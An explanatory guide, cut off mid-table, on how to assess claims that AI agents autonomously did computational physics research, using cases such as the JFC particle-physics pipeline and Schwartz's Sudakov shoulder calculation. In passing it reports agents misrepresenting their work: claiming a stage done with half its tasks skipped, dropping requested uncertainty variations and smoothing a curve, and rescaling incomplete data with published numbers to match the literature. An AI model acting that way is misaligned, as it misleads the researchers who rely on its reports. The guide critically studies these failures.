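# How to evaluate claims that an AI agent autonomously completed a physics research task

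## What the claim says and what must be shown

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works on a task over many steps by planning, writing and running code, and acting on the results. Since 2025, a growing number of papers have described agents that carried out projects in computational physics, which uses computer calculations to work out the consequences of a theory. The claim, in short, is that "an AI agent autonomously completed this physics project".

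Papers hedge this claim to different degrees. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous research*, describes a pipeline that "autonomously produced a submission-grade manuscript with three physics findings", and says in the abstract that a person stepped in where the agent failed to reproduce published results. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) chose a bolder title, *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, but their abstract refers to "substantial portions" of an analysis. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, they gave an agent much of a particle physics analysis and state that they were not testing unsupervised autonomy.

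The claim that an AI agent autonomously completed a physics research task contains four assertions: that a particular system did the work, that the work was a particular task, that the system acted alone, and that it finished. Each needs its own evidence because any one can be false while the rest are true. For example, an agent may finish a task without help, but the task may be much easier than the headline suggests.

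### The system and its runs

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and sets the rules for retrying and stopping. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, the tool descriptions and the history so far. The model answers, often with a command, which the harness runs. The harness then adds the output to the history and prompts the model again, until a stopping rule ends the loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines an agent as the pair of a model and a harness.

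A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final output. Its trace is the stored record of messages, commands, code, logs and output files. Because a model's output varies, two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, so a single successful run is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed three times out of three only about 42% of the time.

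The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected scores from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another, while the six leading models of the time scored within 4.9 points of each other in the first harness. The harness also affects results in physics. In *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to recreate figures from published papers. When the models could only write, run and repair code, generally fewer than half of their scripts ran at all. When the harness also let them look things up in the software manuals, the share rose, though rarely above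 three quarters. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but a paper that names only the model still describes only half of the system.

### What a computational physics project involves

A project starts with a question about a physical system. The physicist chooses a model (a simplified description of the system, not a language model) and writes it down as equations. Few such equations have exact solutions, so a numerical method replaces them with approximate equations that a computer can solve. The physicist then writes and runs the code, estimates the error, compares the results with something already known, and interprets them.

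The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives an example small enough to follow by hand, which is to predict how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model assumes that the ball accelerates at a constant rate *g* with no air resistance, so the exact time to fall from height *h* is *t* = √(2*h*/*g*). The example treats *g* as unknown, somewhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, which gives a time between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds for the 100-metre fall. Five measured drops, from heights of 10 to 50 metres, narrow the range. The experimenters then use the narrowed range to predict the fall time from 60 metres, and compare the prediction with a real drop before predicting the fall from 100 metres.

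Most problems have no exact formula. If the fall had none, a computer would have to calculate it in short time steps. In each step, a simple program moves the ball by its current speed times the length of the step, then increases the speed by *g* times that length. With *g* set to 9.81 and steps of half a second, this method gives 4.77 seconds for the 100-metre fall. Steps of a tenth of a second give 4.57, and steps of a hundredth give 4.52, which agrees with the exact formula to two decimal places. Repeating a calculation at finer settings to see whether the answer stops changing is called a convergence test, and it is most useful when nobody knows the exact answer.

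### Verification, validation and reproduction

Engineers distinguish verification, which measures how accurately the computation solves the model's equations, from validation, which measures how accurately the model represents the real system. In the bowling ball example, the convergence test and the comparison with the exact formula are part of verification, and the measured drop from 60 metres is part of validation. If the ball were a basketball, the program would solve the same equations just as accurately, but its prediction would be worse because the equations leave out air resistance, which slows a basketball noticeably.

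The National Research Council treats both checks as measurements of a difference, not as yes-or-no tests. It insists that they refer to a named quantity, since a model can be accurate for one quantity and poor for another. Validation also covers only the conditions that were observed. Good agreement for a fall from 60 metres is encouraging for a fall from 100, but the committee found no formal way to state how encouraging. No number of successful tests can prove that a complex code is free of errors.

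Third, reproduction means obtaining a published result again by carrying out the described method, though usage varies. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and steps, and uses "replicability" for studies that gather new data. An agent that reproduces a paper usually does something between the two, because it has the description of the method but writes much of the code itself.

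An agent can reproduce a published result without validating it. Gao and colleagues gave their agent an analysis for the CEPC, a future electron–positron collider, and the agent's four main values came within 2% of the published ones. The published values also came from a simulation, so the agreement shows only that two simulations match. There are no measurements from the collider to compare them with.

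### Reproducing, extending and answering an open question

Physics tasks for agents differ in how much someone has decided beforehand. In a reproduction, the paper supplies the question, the model, most of the method and a reference value to compare with the agent's result. In an extension, a person names a new direction from a published paper, and the agent must work out which calculation would answer the question. On an open question, the agent must find the whole approach and sometimes choose the question too. Huang's agent, for example, picked its topic after surveying a collection of 11,083 recent papers.

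The study by Gao and colleagues is useful because it contains a reproduction and an extension on the same subject, which the researchers write "probe different capabilities". Both concern a Bell observable, a number computed from the directions of outgoing particles that is used to test for quantum correlations. For the reproduction, the researchers told the agent not to consult the published values, although nothing technical stopped it from doing so. For the extension, they asked why the simulated detector shifts the observable, a question with no published answer. The agent traced the largest single part of the shift to muon isolation, a rule that discards muons (heavier relatives of the electron) when too much other energy lies close by. It had to abandon a plausible measure of that nearby energy after a check showed that the measure included the muon itself. The reproduction could be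 checked against published values at the end, but a wrong explanation in the extension could be caught only by a test that somebody thought to make.

Benchmark scores from 2026 cannot show whether reproducing a paper is harder for agents than writing a follow-up, because the two benchmarks tested different agents, months apart, under different marking schemes. In *PRBench* (2026), from March, the best agent scored 34% on reproducing physics papers, and no task was correct from end to end. In *Into the Unknown*, from October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that none of 135 follow-up papers written by agents met every condition that scientists had set.

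*TheoPhysEval* (2026) gives better evidence that success at one kind of task does not carry over to others. It consists of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Agents performed the calculations accurately, but the paper also discusses why they had led no breakthroughs in the field as of October 2026. Part of the explanation may be that whoever writes a well-posed problem with a checkable answer has already decided what is worth calculating, which is a large part of the work in research.

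### Acting alone, and finishing

A claim that an agent worked autonomously is a claim about how much people intervened. An intervention is anything a person does after the run starts that changes what the agent knows or does, or what the authors report. Gao and colleagues list their interventions stage by stage. The agent inspected software, wrote scripts, diagnosed failures and proposed checks. The researchers set the objective and the conventions, authorised the large simulation runs, judged whether the proposed checks made physical sense and chose the final claims. Readers need such a list to judge whether "autonomously" fits, because the word could otherwise cover anything from a single prompt to daily supervision.

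"Completed" can also mean different things. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by reporting that the flight is booked, while the actual outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem well in physics. It is a benchmark of 56 tasks that physicists drew from their own research. The agent receives a prompt like the one a group leader might give at the start of a project, and must deliver both numerical results and a paper. The most successful system in November 2026 was Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness, with three runs per task. Its numerical results passed the automatic checks in 45.8% of runs, but only 27.4% of runs also met every requirement that the task's author considered essential to the science. For 44.6% of the tasks, at least one of the three runs passed everything. Someone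 could quote any of these figures as the share of projects that the agent completed. Marking errors add a little more uncertainty. Among 168 runs by another model, GPT-6 Astra, the reviewers found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures.

### Why running code is weak evidence

Computational physics is a good place to test such claims because the whole experiment takes place on a computer. Anyone with the code, the inputs and the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a random simulation repeatable) can rerun the calculation, including at finer settings. Checking afterwards is also the only realistic option. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that nobody can guarantee the reliability of today's large models by design, so physicists have to establish it after the fact. They write mainly about machine learning for data analysis, but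 the argument also applies to agents.

A rerun, however, repeats any mistakes in the original. Suppose that someone types *g* into the bowling ball program as 8.91 instead of 9.81. The program finishes normally and passes the convergence test, but the answer settles at 4.74 seconds instead of 4.52. The exact formula agrees because it uses the same wrong *g* from the same file. Even a real drop from 60 metres might not expose the mistake, because the prediction is off by 0.17 seconds and the timing of a drop in the original example can be wrong by 0.2 seconds. This is a silent error, a mistake that lets the code finish and give a wrong but plausible result. You et al. call the comparison with the formula circular self-verification, a check that depends on the assumption it should test, and list it as a typical failure of GPT-6 Astra.

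Agents make such errors in real physics. Deng and colleagues describe two scripts that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to simulate electrons on a pair of chains. One had the wrong number of particles and the other defined the system's energy in a mathematically unphysical way, but both ran without an error message. Huang's agent computed the orbital magnetization of manganese telluride, the part of its magnetism that comes from the motion of electrons rather than their spin. The components that symmetry forbids came out at practically zero, and the agent rated its confidence as high. But its value was 2.44 times the published one and had the opposite sign. In a later session, the agent was told to look for faults, found the published value and withdrew the rating.

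Huang generalizes from this that in machine learning research, running the experiment shows whether the method works, because the trained model's error either goes down or doesn't. At the frontier of physics, Huang argues, running the calculation gives no such signal, and the correction has to come from published results. This contrast is a little too sharp, because symmetry and convergence checks do catch some errors without published results. But the manganese telluride result passed its symmetry checks, which did not test its size.

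### Questions to put to a claim

A reader can test such a claim by asking the following questions in order, since there is little point in checking the accuracy of a number that no calculation produced.

1. Which model and harness did the work, and what did people give them before the run: the question, the method, working code, notes from earlier attempts?
2. What did anyone do after the run began, including choosing between runs and editing the paper?
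3. Did the agent carry out the calculation it describes? Each reported number should have a provenance, a documented path back to the run that produced it. A number presented as computed that did not come from the stated calculation is a fabrication.
4. Are the numbers right, both as solutions of the equations and as physics?
5. If a result agrees with a known value, could the agent have seen that value, or adjusted the calculation until it matched?
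6. Is there any sign of reasoning about the physics, beyond whatever was enough to pass the test?
7. How many attempts failed, and where do the authors say so?

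## What "autonomously" means and what people supply before the run

A research project involves decisions at six stages: choosing the question, choosing the method, carrying out the calculation, checking it, interpreting the result and writing it up. An agent works autonomously at a stage if it makes the decisions there itself, and nobody makes them for it in the instructions or changes them afterwards. This definition applies to each stage separately, so an accurate claim would be something like "people chose the question and the method, and the agent did the rest".

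The definition covers help given before the run as well as during it. Otherwise, an agent that followed forty pages of instructions without interruption would rank as fully autonomous, even if the instructions contained every decision that needed a physicist.

### Scales of autonomy

Published scales usually rate autonomy with a single level. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels for mathematics and machine learning. At Level 0 there is no AI, at Level 1 a chatbot answers questions, and at Level 2 it writes text or code but does not run the code. At Level 3 an agent writes and runs code, but a person reviews each output and assigns the next task. At Level 4 the person supplies a research plan and the agent works through it for hours or days, with occasional human review.

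Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) define three roles for AI in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*. A supervised research assistant works closely with people, an autonomous scientific assistant carries out predictable tasks with established methods, and an autonomous scientist works on harder research problems. This scale mixes how closely people supervise the agent with how difficult the problem is, which can vary independently.

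Zimmer and colleagues point out that one project can use different levels for different tasks. A single level also leaves out how much the prompt specified, as two analyses by Moreno and colleagues show. Both used the same model and harness, nobody intervened until a late checkpoint, and both would count as Level 4. One measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. Its prompt required the agent to treat one way of producing the Higgs boson as a separate category, estimate a particular background from a named region of the data, and set the uncertainty on the largest background at 10–15%. The other measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how sprays of particles branch. Its prompt named the clustering algorithm and the map's coordinates, but left the selection of collisions, the correction for detector effects and the uncertainties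 to the agent.

People made more of the method decisions in the Higgs analysis, and this is clear only from the prompts. According to the main text, each prompt specified only the goal and the location of the data, but the appendix contradicts this. In its write-up, the agent describes every uncertainty in the Higgs fit as motivated by a measured or published value, including the one set in the prompt.

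### Just Furnish Context

The system behind both analyses is Just Furnish Context (JFC), which Moreno and colleagues presented in March 2026 and updated in June. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and most of what it adds is text. Moreno and colleagues count three components in this specification, although their list has four items:

- a methodology, which describes the phases of a particle physics analysis and what each must produce;
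- review rules, which imitate the layers of internal referees in a large collaboration;
- rules for the agents' behaviour, which fix what each agent receives and hands over and contain no physics;
- domain conventions, which cover software, plotting and particular analysis techniques.

Physicists maintain the conventions and update them after each analysis. The conventions list the standard sources of error for a type of measurement, the checks a correction method needs, and the mistakes experienced analysts know to avoid.

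A coordinating agent delegates all the analysis work to other agents. Each of these starts with no memory and sees only the files it receives. The work goes through five phases:

1. Strategy: an agent surveys two or three published analyses and plans the selection of collisions, the treatment of backgrounds and the list of uncertainties.
2. Exploration: it takes stock of the data and their quality.
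3. Processing: it writes the selection and the corrections, and tests them.
4. Inference: it extracts the result, first from simulated data, then from a random 10% of the real data, and finally from all of them.
5. Documentation: other agents produce the final figures and the report.

The order of the fourth phase comes from blinding, a custom in particle physics. Analysts hide the data that contain the answer until they have fixed the method, so that they cannot steer it towards a result they expect. The JFC pipeline stops after the 10% test, and a person reads a summary and then approves the full analysis, requests changes or halts the run. Moreno and colleagues report no human input before this decision, but their timing data include a period of human review and iteration after it. "A single human decision" is therefore a more accurate description of how the run reached the full data than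 of how the finished report was produced.

Before that point, agents review the work. A physics reviewer sees only the prompt and the document under review, not the methodology or the conventions. A critical reviewer checks the conventions line by line. A third reviewer suggests improvements, and others check the references and the layout. A plot validator runs automatic tests for impossible results, such as negative numbers of collisions. An arbiter then passes the work, sends it back or escalates it, but may not downgrade the validator's most serious warnings. Separate roles let each reviewer look at the work afresh, but every role runs on the same model, so the reviewers may miss the same errors as the agent whose work they check.

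### What JFC produced

The June paper presents six analyses, all by Claude Opus 4.8. Five use data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former electron–positron collider LEP. They cover the properties of the Z boson, its decays to heavy quarks, the Lund jet plane, correlations between particle energies, and the strength of the strong force. The sixth, the Higgs measurement, uses data from the CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The paper also lists four earlier runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on data from DELPHI, another LEP detector, but leaves out their numerical results. A run took roughly ten hours, including waits for usage limits to reset, on a subscription that cost about $200 a month.

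Eight of the nine results with a published counterpart were within two standard deviations of it. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because of an imperfect correction at energies away from the peak. Some of the agreement comes from wide error bars. The agent's uncertainty on the Z boson's mass is about 13 times the published one. Its Higgs signal strength, a ratio that is 1 if the standard theory is right and 0 if there is no signal, is 1.20 ± 1.13, which barely distinguishes between those cases.

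Moreno and colleagues examined only the Higgs and Lund plane results closely. Rebuilding the Higgs statistical model in separate software gave practically the same answer, which is good evidence that the fit was computed correctly. They had no earlier measurement of the Lund plane in electron–positron collisions to compare with, and they call their result a candidate for others to verify. They present the whole set of results as a demonstration of JFC's abilities, not as scientific results. In the spring, their project page carried a similar warning that the analyses had not gone through peer review or a collaboration's review.

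In the Higgs analysis, the agent's first fit to the unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent had assumed a 35% uncertainty on one background, although it had already measured that background in a separate sample. When it used the measurement in the fit, the signal strength rose to 1.20. The new treatment is better physics, but the agent adopted it after seeing the first result, and the change moved the result closer to the expected value, which is what blinding is meant to prevent. A faulty test of fit quality had also made every fit look almost perfect, until the agent replaced it with a standard test that the main fit only narrowly passed.

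The reviewing agents did stop a draft of the Lund plane report from claiming that the data ruled out the leading simulation programs, a claim that rested on an oversimplified treatment of correlated errors. But they let through some figures that made no sense. Moreno and colleagues found that the agents often diagnosed a problem correctly in the report and then left it unfixed, which they consider the most characteristic feature of the agents' work.

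### A physicist at every step

Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) divided the work differently in *Agentic AI*. They used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to measure thrust, which describes the shape of a collision, in ALEPH data. To calculate thrust, physicists find the axis along which the particles' momentum components, ignoring sign, have the largest sum, then divide that sum by the total magnitude of the particles' momenta. The value is 1 if the particles fly out along a single line and 1/2 if they spread evenly in all directions.

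No person wrote any analysis code. A physicist set each goal in a prompt, reviewed what the agent produced, gave feedback and repeated the process. The paper states that "physics decisions remain analyst-owned", and five kinds of decision needed the physicist's approval, including the selection of collisions, the settings of the detector correction and the interpretation. The physicist also inspected the output at every major stage, and once found an unexplained excess of collisions in one direction, which came from a particular region of the detector.

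The agents started with the published ALEPH paper from 2004, internal notes on the data format and calibration, and existing code for selecting collisions and calculating thrust. According to slides by Chen (2026), one of the physicists involved, the agents received no code for the uncertainties or for unfolding, which corrects a measured distribution for detector distortions. The unfolding is therefore better evidence of what the agents could do than the steps that had existing code. It was a substantial task because the detector shifts about two thirds of the collisions out of their true thrust bin. However, its main setting, the number of iterations, came from earlier studies.

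| Stage | Higgs decay (JFC) | Lund plane (JFC) | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People |
| Method | People made several key choices, agents the rest | People chose the algorithm and coordinates, agents the rest | Physicist |
| Execution | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Checking | Agents, then a human decision to unblind | Agents, then a human decision to unblind | Physicist at each stage |
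| Interpretation | Agents | Agents | Physicist |
| Writing | Agents | Agents | Agents drafted most of it, physicist approved it |

The two teams also disagree about how people should use agents. *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics* (Badea, Bossi and colleagues, 2026) argues for small tasks that a physicist can inspect, because a measurement needs expert judgment and a plausible result is not enough. Moreno and colleagues think most such arrangements hold the agents back, and that physicists should spend their time on ideas and on checking the finished analysis. Close supervision gives readers more reason to rely on the thrust measurement, but it makes it harder to judge what an agent can do alone, since nobody can tell which mistakes the agents would have left in.

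### How each input changes the evidence

When people supply the question, the result is no evidence that the agent can judge what is worth measuring. This matters most for the Lund plane measurement, which Moreno and colleagues describe as the first new measurement in particle physics that an agent produced autonomously. People had already noticed that nobody had made this measurement in electron–positron collisions, and they told the agents so in the prompt. Huang's agent chose its own topic, so its work is better evidence of this ability.

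When a prompt names the method, the task tests the agent's implementation rather than its judgment. Implementation can still be hard, as the thrust unfolding shows. But the agent deserves no credit for a numerical setting that the prompt supplied.

Domain conventions also supply knowledge that no single prompt contains. Moreno and colleagues count the handling of systematic uncertainties (errors that more data would not reduce) among the strongest features of JFC's analyses, and each report compares its list of these uncertainties with the lists in published work. But the conventions already list the standard ones, so a complete list shows that the agents can follow instructions and apply them to new data. It is weaker evidence that they would have thought of the list themselves. Physicists also revise the conventions after each analysis, so later runs benefit from mistakes in earlier ones.

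The effect of curated notes and prepared data is easiest to see where they are missing. Moreno and colleagues had ALEPH data that another physicist had already processed, but the agent had to extract the DELPHI data from an old format itself. In *From prompt to paper*, Liko checked the DELPHI analysis that counts the types of neutrino and was impressed by the extraction and by the agent's command of the literature. But a large part of the data seemed to be missing, and the agent had not selected the good periods of data-taking or used the collision rates recorded for each period. Liko concluded that the public documentation needed to explain both. Supplied material can also pass on errors. The agent had copied a fault from one of the simpler example programs, which made some collisions unreadable.

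Reference papers also supply methods, and often the answer. For the ALEPH analyses, JFC could search a library of papers, proceedings and theses from the experiments. In the DELPHI neutrino analysis, the prompt itself gave the original LEP result of 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Liko found that the agent rescaled its incomplete data using published numbers. After such rescaling, agreement with the literature would be weak evidence that the agent had measured anything.

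Validated tools are programs that people have already tested and that the agent only has to call. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, explain that with such tools the remaining risk lies in choosing, configuring and combining them. A correct result shows that the agent can do those things, but is little evidence of whether it could have written the tools. Menzo and colleagues classify both JFC and the thrust project as free-form systems, in which agents write most of the code themselves. That makes the two projects stronger evidence of programming ability, but leaves more code to check.

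People can also supply a test of success. One of Badea and colleagues' prompts required that the corrected distribution, once passed back through the simulated detector, reproduce the original data within statistical precision. An agent given such a test can keep trying until it passes, without having to design the test itself by working out what could go wrong, which is often the harder part.

### Whose expertise is it?

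The best argument for JFC's claim is that human researchers also receive most of these things. Moreno and colleagues compare the methodology to the guidance a graduate student gets during a thesis, and the methodology and conventions together to a graduate course curriculum. A thesis still counts as the student's own work when a supervisor has explained the standard uncertainties. Some conventions are also habits of the field that no one could deduce. And JFC's specification contains no half-finished analysis for the agents to fill in.

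The specification may contain much of the expertise that readers will credit to the model, because it prescribes the order of work, the required checks and when to compare results with published analyses. The model might do badly without these instructions, and a less capable one might do nearly as well if it had them.

The comparison with a student justifies calling the execution autonomous. It is less helpful for judging expertise, because examiners can question a student about each choice and have seen other students do badly after the same training. The equivalent for an agent is to change the instructions or the model and see how the results change.

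### Separating the model from the harness

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Two are needed here. The first removes the specification but keeps the same model, prompt, data and software. The second replaces the model and keeps the specification.

The credit for a result may not divide cleanly between the model and the specification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model succeeds in 70% of runs with the specification and 20% without it, while a weaker model succeeds in 30% with it and 10% without. The specification adds 50 points for the strong model but only 20 for the weaker one. The extra 30 points come from using the strong model and the specification together, and should not be credited to either one alone. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 20% one takes a dozen or so runs of each pairing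 of model and specification. At ten hours a run, all four pairings, including those without the specification, would need about 500 hours.

Moreno and colleagues began the second ablation by repeating the Higgs analysis with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Fable 5, using the same prompt and specification. All three results were compatible with the standard theory, although Fable 5's best value was negative. With one run per model and such large uncertainties, the results are almost no evidence of which model is better, and they present the comparison only as a hint. The GPT-5.5 run also used an agent based on Codex, which is itself a harness, so probably more than the model changed.

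They had not run the first ablation by June, but they plan to compare detailed specifications with minimal guidance and to repeat identical runs to see how much the results vary. The specification could do some harm, since they also report that agents ignore instructions buried in a long context. Menzo and colleagues want future tests to record the task, the prompts and workspace, the model, its provider, the harness and the tools separately, so that researchers can vary one while keeping the rest fixed. They also recommend reporting the worst runs along with the average. In September 2026 their framework for such tests was still in preparation, and Novak, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Publications*, described their comparison of agents across models and tasks as ongoing.

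## Human help during and after the run

A count of human interventions, though the simplest way to report them, can mislead because interventions differ in how much they contribute to the physics. A single sentence about a wrong equation may supply the idea on which the whole result depends, while restarting a crashed program twenty times adds nothing to the physics.

### Kinds of intervention

It is more useful to sort interventions by what they contribute. Suppose that an agent is calculating how long a basketball takes to fall 100 metres and has left out air resistance. People could help in five ways:

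- Operational help keeps the run going. A person restarts a program, approves a command or asks for a progress report.
- Procedural help concerns how to work, whatever the problem is, such as "repeat the calculation with smaller time steps".
- Diagnostic help points to a fault and leaves the agent to find the cause, such as "that time looks too short".
- Conceptual help supplies physics, such as "include air resistance".
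- Selection and editing come afterwards. A person reports the best of five runs, or deletes a wrong claim from the paper.

Whether help is diagnostic or conceptual depends on how precise the message is. If a human tells the agent "a force is missing" instead of "something is wrong," the agent no longer has to search everywhere and has very little left to find.

Two questions then help to judge how much an intervention matters:

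1. Could someone ignorant of this physics problem have written the message?
2. Would the run have succeeded without it?

The question about ignorance covers the timing of a message as well as its words, because knowing when to type "that time looks too short" requires some idea of how long that time should be. The question about success needs an experiment in which researchers restore the run's saved state from just before the message and let the agent continue without it, several times. A paper that doesn't report this experiment should present its answer as an opinion.

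Human help counts most heavily against a claim of autonomy when it required knowledge of physics and the agent would not have succeeded without it. Some help meets only one of these conditions. Restarting a program takes no physics, but the run may depend on it. Pointing out that the agent left out air resistance takes some physics, but the agent might have noticed the omission itself an hour later.

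In 2026, an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem connected with prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a member of staff, prompted the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Sumner is not a mathematician, according to the company, and so could hardly have supplied the mathematics.

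Expertise usually helps. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code use, success depended on how well people understood their problem, not on whether they had trained in coding. But people who understand a problem may also give the agent more suitable tasks, so these data cannot show how much a physicist's messages contribute to a research project.

### Schwartz and the Sudakov shoulder

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, has described in unusual detail how he helped Claude Opus 4.5 with a calculation in particle theory. He supervised the work during the last two weeks of December 2025 and published it as *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026).

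The calculation concerns collisions between electrons and positrons. The C-parameter measures how the resulting particles spread out, from 0 if they fly apart along a single line to 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. A collision that produces only three particles cannot give a value above 3/4, which it reaches when the three have equal energies and fly off at 120° to each other. The simplest approximation includes only such collisions, so its predicted distribution stops abruptly at 3/4. The next approximation allows a fourth particle and fills in the region above 3/4. But its prediction there contains the squared logarithm of *C* − 3/4, which grows without limit as *C* approaches 3/4, a point physicists call the Sudakov shoulder.

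They repair the prediction by adding up the largest logarithms from every order of approximation, which is called resummation. This requires a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that they can calculate separately. Here the parts are a hard function for the original three particles, a jet function for the radiation close to each of their three directions, and a soft function for low-energy radiation.

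In a post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz says he picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself. Under the rules, he could guide Claude only with text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if those models had also received only text prompts.

He first asked for the whole paper in a single request, including the derivation, numerical checks and a final plot with uncertainties. Every leading model failed. He then had Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each propose a plan and merge the best ideas, which produced 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks in order and saved a summary of each in a separate file. After three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations.

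Much of the early help was operational or procedural. Schwartz needed no physics expertise to restart Claude when it crashed during the second stage, or to point out that half the tasks were missing when it said it had finished the first stage after 7 of 14.

Schwartz found the worst problems when he studied the results closely. Physicists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying certain settings in the hard, jet and soft parts and plotting the spread as a band. Schwartz had asked for all three variations. Claude decided the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve because it was not smooth enough. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the altered one, so a reader could not have found the fault by looking at the figure.

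The factorization formula was also wrong, and everything after it depended on it. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Even Schwartz did not notice at first, and he took hours to confirm that this was the problem. In an eighteen-word message, he then told Claude, "Your collinear sector is wrong" (the part that describes radiation close to the three directions), and asked it to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated what followed from it.

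The message contained no derivation, and Claude still had a demanding calculation to do, but the message did name the missing object, a new jet function that measures momentum only at right angles to the plane of the three original particles. The paper's introduction presents this function as one of the work's novelties. Schwartz judged that Claude could not have found the error by itself.

| Intervention | Kind | Could an outsider have written it? | Would the run have succeeded without it? |
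|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting Claude after a crash | Operational | Yes | No |
| Pointing out the skipped tasks | Procedural | Yes | Unclear |
| Questioning a suspicious term, ln 3 | Diagnostic | No | Unclear |
| Asking for a new jet function | Conceptual | No | Probably not |
| Moving labels in the figures | Editing | Yes | Yes, as far as the physics goes |

The last column contains judgments because Schwartz reports no reruns without these messages. Some of his other help is harder to classify. He walked Claude through the field's standard cross-checks, each of which exposed errors. Another particle theorist could have listed these checks without knowing anything about this problem, and a harness could include such a list in its instructions.

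### What "Claude performed all calculations" conveys

According to the abstract, Claude performed all calculations, the numerical analysis and the manuscript preparation, "working under physicist supervision". The acknowledgments add that Schwartz conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants and validated the calculations. Together these statements fairly describe the division of labour. A reader who sees only "Claude performed all calculations" would learn who did the algebra and wrote the code, but could easily conclude that Claude also knew when the results were wrong.

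The word "all" is also slightly too strong. The acknowledgments list the soft function among Claude's calculations, but Schwartz writes in the post that Claude's first version relied on an unsupported assumption and that GPT eventually solved the integral.

The totals Anthropic published with the post include 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 50–60 hours of human oversight. That is roughly one message for every four seconds of oversight, so Schwartz can have typed only a small share of them. The hours are a better measure of his help than the message count because they include the time he spent finding out what was wrong.

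The project took Schwartz two weeks with Claude. He could only guess how long it would have taken without AI, but he estimated three to five months, and that Claude made him ten times faster. Those durations imply a speedup of about six to eleven times, so ten is near the top of the range. He concluded that language models could not yet do original theoretical physics autonomously, though they could greatly speed up experts' work.

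### Later attempts with newer models

By September 2026, a one-sentence prompt had been enough for another difficult calculation in particle theory. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel, a former physicist, recounts challenging AI companies to do something in his old field that was out of reach because it required too much computation. The target was a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to calculate the probability of a particular collision outcome. They approach the exact answer by adding corrections, counted in loops, and the work grows steeply with each loop. For six particles in a simplified theory used to test new methods, the human record was eight loops.

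In the *Science and Technology Daily* article *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, 张 (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 a one-sentence description of the problem and afterwards asked only for a progress report every few hours. Claude calculated the nine-loop amplitude by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Each route cost one or two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, whose group had set the eight-loop record, independently verified the result.

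Anyone could have written the requests for progress reports, so they are no reason to doubt that Claude did the physics. But the nine-loop amplitude calculation used a newer model than the Sudakov shoulder calculation and was a different kind of problem. For the nine-loop amplitude, Claude could follow a method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts from a large set of candidate functions and eliminates those that violate physical conditions. Schwartz's Sudakov shoulder problem also had a close precedent, but it needed a change that Claude did not recognize. Repeating his original one-line request with a newer model would compare the models more directly, though still imperfectly, because the published paper now contains the answer.

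In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), published in October, Schwartz explains that he stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for these calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but of little scientific interest at first, so Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the work towards questions that mattered in each field. Their help was also conceptual, but it concerned what to calculate rather than how.

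### The Monte Carlo case study

The CEPC study by Gao and colleagues is a good example of planned supervision. Their table lists who did what in five stages. The version here is condensed and also gives the kind of help.

| Stage | Agent | People | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial audit | Inspected the published paper and local files, recorded ambiguities | Set the objective, materials and restrictions | Mostly before the run |
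| Theory | Implemented the conventions, built consistency tests | Required tests from first principles, rejected arbitrary rescaling | Procedural |
| Production | Built and tested the simulation chain | Authorised large runs and major changes | Operational |
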